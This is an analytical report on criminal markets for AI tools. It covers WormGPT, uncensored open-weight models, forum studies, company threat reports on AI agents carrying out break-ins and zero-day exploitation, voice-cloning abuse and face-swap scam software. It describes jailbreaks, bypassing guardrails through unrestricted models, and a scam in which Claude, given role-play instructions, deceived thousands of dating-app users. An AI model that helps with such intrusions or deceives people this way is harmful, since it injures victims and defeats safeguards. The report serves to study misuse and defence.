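WormGPT first went on sale on HackForums, an English-language forum where many cybercrime tools are sold, for €500 to €5,000. Its seller described it as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, traced it to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who said roughly 200 customers had paid. At the advertised prices, those sales would total €100,000 to €1 million, though he may have offered discounts. He said he wasn't doing it for the money.

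These customers were paying for a version of GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model from 2021. The programmer told a prospective buyer that he had added training data about malware, according to the security company SOCRadar. But he told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from "any other uncensored AI". The best-known evidence that it worked was a single email it wrote for another security company, SlashNext, which had asked for a message that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice. SlashNext called the result "remarkably persuasive" but doesn't seem to have tried it on anyone.

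More than a hundred news outlets covered WormGPT. By early August its maker had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime and was calling the product uncensored rather than criminal, but he was still telling forum members that it could write malware most antivirus programs would miss. He shut it down on August 8, the day Krebs published his article. The makers blamed the media coverage, though the security company Sophos, in *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, was not sure this was the real reason.

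Publicity had also ended DeepNude in 2019, but buyers kept working copies that others could repackage. WormGPT's closure had even less effect, because GPT-J was still free to download and anyone could use the name. Information Security Buzz reported that later products called WormGPT ran on Grok and Mixtral, two mainstream models.

FraudGPT appeared in July 2023, while WormGPT was still on sale. Its seller claimed it could "create undetectable malware" and find security holes, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Cybercriminals Now Touting Criminal Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The big cybercrime forums often removed its sales threads for breaking their rules, and the seller moved his advertising elsewhere, according to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* Forum moderators therefore did more to interrupt FraudGPT's sales than 4chan's moderators have done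 about sexual deepfakes, though nobody has counted how many customers the seller lost.

### Free models and the people who recommend them

Anyone who wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse requests can start with a free one. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count the "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, those without working safeguards. They started with models and training datasets they knew were uncensored and followed links from them to other models, reasoning that a model usually inherits this trait from whatever its developer built it on. Their software classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models they mapped as uncensored. They tested 84 of these and found that all were uncensored.

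That total covers more than criminal tools. The most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose one that its developer released without a filter and that others build on. Of the 52 websites that the team linked to uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

Lin and colleagues also searched three cybercrime forums for 1,124 keywords taken from the models' names. They collected 16,106 listings, of which 32 were relevant after more filtering and a check by hand. The low share, 0.2%, mainly reflects how many listings matched the keywords by accident. It doesn't measure how much of what forum members post concerns uncensored models, because the listings were not a sample of all posts. The count of 32 is more informative, since it is small for three large forums. It is also a minimum, because the search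 would miss any seller who didn't name the underlying model, and at least one company had renamed its models to hide where they came from.

Twenty of the 32 listings promoted apps. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to set up a free equivalent at home, and one member shared a program for doing so. They played much the same role as the teachers on 4chan, but they also undercut the people selling chatbots on the same forums, because a customer who followed their advice had no reason to pay €500 for WormGPT.

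Some of the same researchers had earlier traced 212 malicious chatbot services to only eight underlying models. Many sellers were evidently offering the same few products under different names.

### What forum members did with AI

Advertisements don't show whether a product works. To find out what buyers thought, Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, going back more than 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from a plain description) and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025.

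Software grouped these threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them. Some were chosen at random and others by a language model asked to find discussions of AI-assisted programming. The model's selection made programming look far more important than it was, since the random threads showed that forum members mostly used AI for other things.

People were curious about criminal chatbots, but few seemed to find them very useful. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and complained that the code didn't work unless an expert fixed it. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using these tools successfully to learn or to build something that worked. Discussion of them declined from early 2024. People who said they had developed one of the chatbots, which also ran on GPT-J 6B, posted a closing statement that year calling it "nothing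 more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

The amount of discussion about AI is hard to judge. The software never found more than 100 new threads in a month on any one AI topic, but these counts are too low because it failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six discussion boards devoted to AI.

Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. They saved time on routine work, and most of the success stories came from members' day jobs and hobbies. When one member explained how to disguise malware with the help of a chatbot, another replied that threat analysts would be celebrating if this was the next generation of malware. The team found no serious malware for sale that had a language model built into it. Most criminals buy or copy scripts that already work, so few of them need a tool that writes new ones.

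AI caught on in schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little from each attempt:

- Search-engine fraud: People fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. Many were using chatbots to write the text. Google's own AI summaries had reduced visits to their sites, and some responded by publishing even more.
- Bot farming: Operators of fake social media accounts used AI to make them behave less predictably, which makes them harder for platforms to detect.
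- Romance scams: Some scammers used chatbots to talk to more victims at once. Others used AI images and voices to be more convincing to a few.

Even these schemes needed a lot of human work. Members rewrote text so Google wouldn't penalise it and introduced automated posts slowly so platforms wouldn't ban the accounts. One member, discussing AI-generated influencers, guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

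### Guardrails and crowded markets

Hughes and colleagues give two main reasons why AI didn't change more. One is guardrails, the restrictions that companies build into their chatbots. Jailbreaks for the mainstream models were easy to find at first, but from late 2024 forum members complained that new ones were scarce and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but these were slower and gave worse answers. The researchers argue that constant interruptions make it too costly to build a business that depends on getting past guardrails, not that guardrails stop a determined person.

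The other reason is saturation, which is also the last stage of the model of criminal innovation that the paper uses. When everyone can produce a thousand web pages or love letters, each one earns less. Members said that potential victims had grown wary of automated messages, and some romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead. A few concluded that they would make more money by having a real person reply.

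The evidence for saturation is good because the complaints come from the people losing money. The evidence that guardrails limited hacking is weaker, because the study offers a simpler explanation. If most criminals use ready-made scripts and the rest can get help with ordinary programming without a jailbreak, guardrails may have blocked something few people needed. The open-weight models that people used instead were also less capable, so their disappointing results can't separate the effect of guardrails from the effect of model quality.

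Guardrails seem to matter more for abusive images. Hughes and colleagues found a seller charging $1 for a fake nude in 2023 and suggest that changes in this price could show how well guardrails work. By 2026, nudify websites were charging 10 to 50 cents an image. By that measure, guardrails on mainstream models haven't kept the price up, probably because sellers can use open-weight models that have none.

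### The forums in 2026

Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs instead of only suggesting code, improved a great deal after the original data ended, so Hughes and colleagues added threads up to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290. If they collected the new threads in the same way, the monthly number of matching threads rose from about 2,600 to about 11,000.

Many forum members had adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They still used it mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Many members announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then found that nobody would buy them. Prices for programming work were falling, and some members were taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from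 fraud. The researchers concluded that by mid-2026 there was still no sign of major disruption in hacking.

Sophos' researchers saw much the same on forums in early 2026. *AI in the underground* describes sellers of access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, advertisements for "AI-enabled" tools whose claims Sophos hadn't checked, and members worried that AI would take away their work writing malware. It also found a sign of growing demand in established members' advertisements, since January, for specialists to put AI to use for them, which suggests they saw some value in it but didn't know how to get it themselves.

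Google Threat Intelligence Group had reached a more alarming conclusion, that the underground market for illicit AI tools "has matured in 2025" and had lowered the barrier for less skilled attackers. It based this on the number and variety of tools on offer, while Hughes and colleagues looked at whether buyers reported any success. Many tools can be on offer without helping the people who buy them. The evidence from the forums supports Google's claim about the supply of tools but not its claim about their effect.

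### What the AI companies saw

Companies that run the models can see activity that people don't post about on forums. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps with the added forum data. It describes AI agents carrying out much of the work of a break-in.

Anthropic suspects that people involved in several of the cases were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. After breaking into one software provider, the attackers took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, they used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly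 three hours.

A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations and their suppliers in spring 2026. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic also found a group in China, including at least two undergraduates, that had set up AI agents to look for security flaws around the clock. One part of the operation found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

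In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google is highly confident that the criminals found and exploited it with the help of an AI model, though not one of Google's, and this was the first such case it had reported. The code had features typical of AI output, including textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google warned the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

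Hughes and colleagues found no credible account on the forums of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw. Forum members probably had not done so, but some criminals now have.

#### Why the forums missed it

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, forum members would be selling tools and guides based on it. This reasoning works well for nudify tools, whose sellers have to advertise to strangers, but less well for people who profit from stealing data and extorting its owners, because they gain nothing from teaching competitors. The researchers acknowledge that their archive leaves out invitation-only groups and that successful users may keep quiet.

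Their paper's title refers to two possible futures. In "vibercrime", AI saves time but criminal businesses work much as before. In "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from science fiction, one person can use AI to do the work of a criminal gang. Activity on the forums still looks like vibercrime. Some of Anthropic's cases are closer to Stand-Alone Complex, although people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

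Anthropic's cases are also limited as evidence. The company writes that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found, so they show what some attackers can do but not how many are doing it. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, although reporting that its own product helped with major break-ins may not improve its reputation.

### Whether beginners can now do it

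Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop took this to mean that lone criminals had caught up with state hackers. If so, the main conclusion from the forums, that AI hasn't lowered the skill barrier for beginners, would be out of date.

The people in these cases may have done with AI what once took a team, but the cases don't quite establish that a beginner could. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a fleet of rented computers to search 1.8 million Android apps for exposed credentials. One of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist used Claude to build a custom scanner and find a previously undocumented way into websites, but Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could do without it.

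*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on the user's profile, how much the model contributed and the potential harm. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Users also asked for somewhat less help with building tools and more with work inside a victim's network, such as finding accounts.

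A user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is no longer a good indicator of how dangerous an AI-assisted attacker is. But they included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. Beginners who got nowhere would have left less to analyse, and excluding them would make skill look less important than it is. The score also measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues add that better detection may explain part of the rise.

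Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network, a typical step in a serious break-in. Most still used it to prepare. The forum finding therefore probably still holds for most beginners, but it is less certain than it was at the end of 2025. It doesn't apply to small groups with some skill, who can clearly do more than before.

### Romance scams and the limits of guardrails

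The forum study's findings about fraud have held up better. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese company using Claude to run fake profiles on a network of more than 20 dating apps that promised only human matches. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 fake profiles sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 real people. Hughes and colleagues had found that romance scammers used AI to handle more conversations but still needed human help, and this company did the same on a much larger scale. It paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, because the AI couldn't do that convincingly. About one profile in four belonged to one of these workers.

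The case also shows that guardrails are weakest when individual messages look harmless. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed serious illness. The company running the scam gave Claude instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the customer believed the other person was real. A chatbot can refuse a request for malware because the request itself looks suspicious, but a flirtatious message looks the same in a scam as in a lawful companion app. Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by looking at the whole operation.

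Guardrails on hacking may be more effective. All of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and failed. This fits the argument that restrictions work, but Mythos was also not available to the general public, which may explain its absence from the cases equally well. Attackers who used the less protected models did a great deal of damage before Anthropic banned them.

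### Buying and stealing access

The forum study's best-supported finding is now that criminals prefer mainstream products. Sophos saw people selling access to the main chatbots, and Google found a professional trade in anonymous premium accounts. Hughes and colleagues saw a rise in scams that offered fake Claude access. Anthropic identified one such group, whose customers thought they were buying discounted Claude access but got a different model and software that stole their passwords.

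WormGPT's customers paid for a weak model that had no restrictions. Three years later, criminals were paying for or stealing the strongest models they could get, even though those models had restrictions. Because these criminals used mainstream products from the start, their techniques did not have to spread there from fringe ones.

AI companies have more control over this trade than anyone has over copies of GPT-J, because they can ban accounts. But as on Telegram, banned users can move to new accounts. In a case about copying Claude's abilities, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Nobody has published how many banned cybercriminals return.

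Stolen API keys are harder to deal with. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and identifies the account to bill. An attacker who steals one can use the model at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner can stop the attacker from using the key by cancelling it, but has to notice the theft first.

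## Voice cloning and live face-swapping sold for fraud

The first people known to have abused modern voice cloning on a large scale also started with a mainstream product. In January 2023 a start-up called ElevenLabs opened a public test of software that copies a voice from a recording. Within days, on January 29, 4chan users posted clips in which celebrities, including the actor Emma Watson and the podcaster Joe Rogan, seemed to make racist and other abusive remarks, VICE reported. Some members shared links to the free demo, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023).

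ElevenLabs responded the next day, admitting to "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, and asked the public which further checks to add, such as payment details or identity documents, a recording of the customer reading a set text, or staff approval of every clone. By Wednesday it had chosen to require payment. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that the company would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and release a tool for detecting AI-made audio.

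Charging deters people who are only playing around and ties the account to a card, but it doesn't establish whose voice is in the recording. That October a voice actor discovered that someone had cloned her voice for a sexually explicit scene. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023) records that ElevenLabs gave her no satisfactory response.

Tracing also has limits. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott’s AI voice speaking* reports that an ally of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, had made the recording with ElevenLabs. The company banned the account responsible, but only after voters had received the call. In February it changed its policy on impersonating public figures.

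### What the cloning services check

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse*, an audit of six voice-cloning services. It concluded that four of them didn't take basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. The testers used existing recordings of an employee. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box or give a similar assurance that they had the right to the voice.

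Descript made customers record a consent statement, similar to the set text ElevenLabs had suggested in 2023, but Consumer Reports noted that people could easily get around this requirement. Resemble AI also did somewhat better than the first four, though the testers found weaknesses there too.

ElevenLabs was one of the few services that charged for creating a clone, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Its payment rule had therefore lasted two years, but the testers still didn't have to prove anything about the speaker. A fee does little to deter a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars, and anyone unwilling to pay can use a competitor that doesn't charge. The audit tested only what the six services would allow, not how often criminals use them.

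### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) listed AI-related schemes separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It attributed $893 million in losses to them, based on 22,364 complaints, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI* break the figures down by type of fraud.

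| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier | $3 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The best-known use of voice cloning, a call from a "relative" who urgently needs money, accounted for just over $5 million in reported losses. That is less than 1% of the AI-linked total and about one dollar in 4,000 of all reported losses.

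These figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI thinks they may be too low, since a victim who never suspected a fake voice wouldn't mention one. Some could also be too high. If the count relies on complaints that mention AI, it may include fake investments that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the fraudsters used no AI. That might partly explain why investment fraud has the largest share. One year of data can't show whether AI-linked losses are growing.

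Older people don't seem to be especially exposed to AI fraud, despite the many warnings about calls to grandparents. They lost $352 million of the AI-linked total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That is 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses reported to the FBI.

### Face-swapping with customer support

Investment fraud, the largest category, includes scams in which someone befriends a victim over weeks of messages and then recommends a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal groups run many of these scams. Most were low-level scammers, mainly trafficking survivors. They described standardised training, scripts to copy and paste, and lessons in providing "emotional value" to a target.

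Nearly all of this work is texting, which chatbots can do. In a week-long test with 22 volunteers, 46% did what a chatbot asked, compared with 18% for a human operator. The volunteers thought both were people. A victim can still ask for a video call, but live face-swapping software lets whoever answers appear with the face from the profile.

Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, bought a live face-swapping program in spring 2026 and described the purchase in *‘HELLO BOSS’*. The Vietnamese anti-scam group ChongLuaDao translated the article as *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026). The seller worked through Telegram and charged $1,998 a year, plus $498 for each custom face, payable in cryptocurrency. A free one-day trial included a few ready-made faces.

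Most of what the seller provided Cox was setup and support. The seller checked that his computer was powerful enough, opened a private chat group for him and had a technician install everything remotely. The seller then gave a live demonstration, built a face from his selfies the same day, and told him how to use the program with WhatsApp and Zoom. ChongLuaDao's founder gave 404 Media screenshots in which the seller offered to send someone to install the software in parts of Cambodia.

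The technology was largely free. A security researcher who examined the files found a face-swapping model from InsightFace, a company that publishes it for research only. Customers were therefore paying mainly for the kind of help that beginners on 4chan get from guides and volunteer teachers.

The fake looked terrible on the first stand-in, whose face was a different shape from Cox's. It was convincing on the second, even though he was on public Wi-Fi in a coffee shop, but it warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face. Detection software may not do much better than people. In a 2025 study, a detector that was right 89% of the time on ordinary samples classified nearly all of this seller's fakes as genuine.

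#### How big the business is

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the seller had received over $4 million since October 2023. That would buy about 2,000 one-year licences without custom faces at the 2026 price, so the seller had a few thousand customers at most. But many scammers could use the same licence if a compound shared it.

In December 2025, the seller's official channel disappeared after WIRED asked Telegram about the seller. Sales continued, and Cox bought his copy afterwards. The wallet he paid into had received $253,000 since January 6, or roughly $60,000 a month, about half the seller's long-run average. Losing the channel may have reduced sales, or the seller may have had other wallets.

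404 Media found other programs with similar prices or abilities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that some compounds have in-house teams that build deepfake and translation tools, so those compounds don't need to buy one.

The same compounds also buy other AI software. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined 007TG, a set of tools that scammers in the Philippines had used. One tool sent automated replies across 15 messaging platforms. Another used more than 20 AI models to report on employees' behaviour, and in a scam compound those employees may be held against their will. 007TG closed in December 2025, and its operators blamed hackers.

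### Closing Huione Guarantee

Guarantee marketplaces protect scammers who buy software from strangers and can't go to court if it doesn't work. They are networks of Chinese-language Telegram groups in which merchants leave a deposit that the marketplace uses to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. Merchants offer stolen data, deepfake tools and, above all, money laundering. Customers pay in USDT, a digital coin that the company Tether keeps at the value of one US dollar.

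Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian conglomerate, was the largest. Lawfare reported estimates by the tracing company Elliptic that by January 2025 it had more than 900,000 users and its merchants had received at least $24 billion since 2021, including over $4 billion in the last quarter of 2024.

On May 1, 2025, the US Treasury announced plans to cut Huione's parent group off from the American financial system. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* dates Huione's announcement that it was ending its escrow service to May 11. On May 13, Telegram removed the marketplace's channels and those of a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee. Because Huione's announcement came before the ban, the Treasury's action may have contributed more to the closure than Telegram's did.

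#### Where the merchants went

Huione sent its merchants to Tudou Guarantee, a smaller marketplace in which it had bought a 30% stake the year before. TRM Labs found former Huione merchants there using the same cryptocurrency wallets. This is much stronger evidence of displacement than the forum totals after MrDeepFakes closed, because a wallet used on both marketplaces almost certainly belongs to the same seller.

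| Service | Daily money received after the ban (TRM Labs) | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | Rose from $30 million to $40 million, then back to $30 million | Elliptic treats it as closed |
| Tudou Guarantee | Rose nearly 70-fold | Closed in early 2026 |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Rose by almost 90% | The US imposed sanctions and seized its channels in September 2026 |
| Huione Pay, the group's payment company | Rose 50%, then settled about 10% above its earlier level | Cambodia's central bank closed it |

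On these figures, Telegram's ban didn't reduce Huione's trade. The marketplace was handling $30 million a day just before the ban and the same amount afterward. TRM Labs describes that as half its 2024 peak, but the drop happened before the ban. Tudou's 70-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because it started from a small base.

Elliptic found no lasting fall in volume across the whole market a month after the Huione ban, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. Tudou and Xinbi together were later handling close to $2 billion a month, according to an Elliptic figure that WIRED published and Schneier repeated in *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*. Huione alone had averaged about $1.3 billion a month at the end of 2024.

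All these estimates come from companies that sell cryptocurrency tracing to banks and police. Large figures are good advertising for them, and outsiders can't easily check which wallets they have assigned to which market. But TRM Labs and Elliptic, which compete with each other, both found that the trade moved instead of stopping, though they disagree about how much of it stayed at Huione.

#### What ended the successors

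American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down* reports that Tudou stopped operating in January 2026, after the arrest and extradition of Chen Zhi, the alleged head of a network of scam centres. In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Elliptic co-founder Tom Robinson attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese police.

This closure may have reduced trade more than Telegram's ban did. Robinson wrote later in 2026 that Xinbi was handling $35 million a day, or about $1 billion a month. If so, the two marketplaces' combined trade had fallen by nearly half since the $2 billion estimate. Part of the lost trade probably moved to the dozens of smaller marketplaces he mentions.

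Xinbi returned to Telegram soon after the May 2025 ban. When asked why it was still there, Telegram said it no longer prohibited guarantee marketplaces, arguing that they help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. Some customers may well use them for that, but Robinson says Xinbi is almost entirely devoted to scams. Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026.

The United States followed on September 9. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the government sanctioned Xinbi and two companies that supported it, obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels, and took $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help. That sum is about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. The threat of further freezes may have more effect, since Xinbi told users it would switch to a digital coin that is harder to seize, complaining of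 "Tether's arbitrary freezing of addresses". Robinson expected that Xinbi would try to relaunch but find it very hard under sanctions.

Di Girolamo notes that 007TG closed around the time trade in Tudou's public groups stopped, but found no proof that the two were linked. Nobody has compared sales of face-swapping software before and after any of these closures. The marketplace totals can't be used for this, because they consist mostly of laundering. The $4 million that Chainalysis traced to one face-swap seller is about 0.01% of the $31 billion that passed through Huione in its lifetime. A monthly record of that seller's wallets around May 2025 would be far more informative, and Chainalysis presumably has the data.

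### The toolmaker and the marketplace

ElevenLabs runs its model on its own computers, so it could change its rules in three days. InsightFace had published its model for anyone to download. It told 404 Media that it has no control over what anonymous people do with its research code, and that criminal use violates its licence, which the face-swap seller was already ignoring.

Closing a marketplace affects sellers regardless of which model they use. But the marketplace provided only trust between buyers and sellers, which another marketplace could provide within weeks. Asia Times quotes Chainalysis making a similar point about money launderers, who advertise and take deposits on these marketplaces but do the laundering themselves. The face-swap seller also built trust directly through free trials and live demonstrations, so it may depend less on a marketplace's guarantee than a launderer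 who asks to hold a customer's money.

Prosecuting the sellers would remove the people who provide the support. Erin West, a former prosecutor, told 404 Media that this is difficult because the technology is legal, so a court would need proof that the seller knew its customers were scammers or deliberately ignored the fact. Cox's seller sent him a sample video call with the logo of the Washington, DC, police, which might help prove this.

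Companies that carry the calls could also warn users about fakes. Zoom told 404 Media that it would add a warning for synthetic audio and video in the summer of 2026. A detector inside the call would work regardless of which program made the fake, but this seller's fakes had already fooled one detector, and fraudsters could move the victim to another app.

ElevenLabs' payment rule is hard to compare with Telegram's ban on Xinbi because no one measured the rule's effect. The rule was still in force when Consumer Reports tested the service more than two years later, while the ban barely outlasted the month. But the testers could clone a voice by ticking a box, so the rule did little to stop a customer who was willing to pay and lie.
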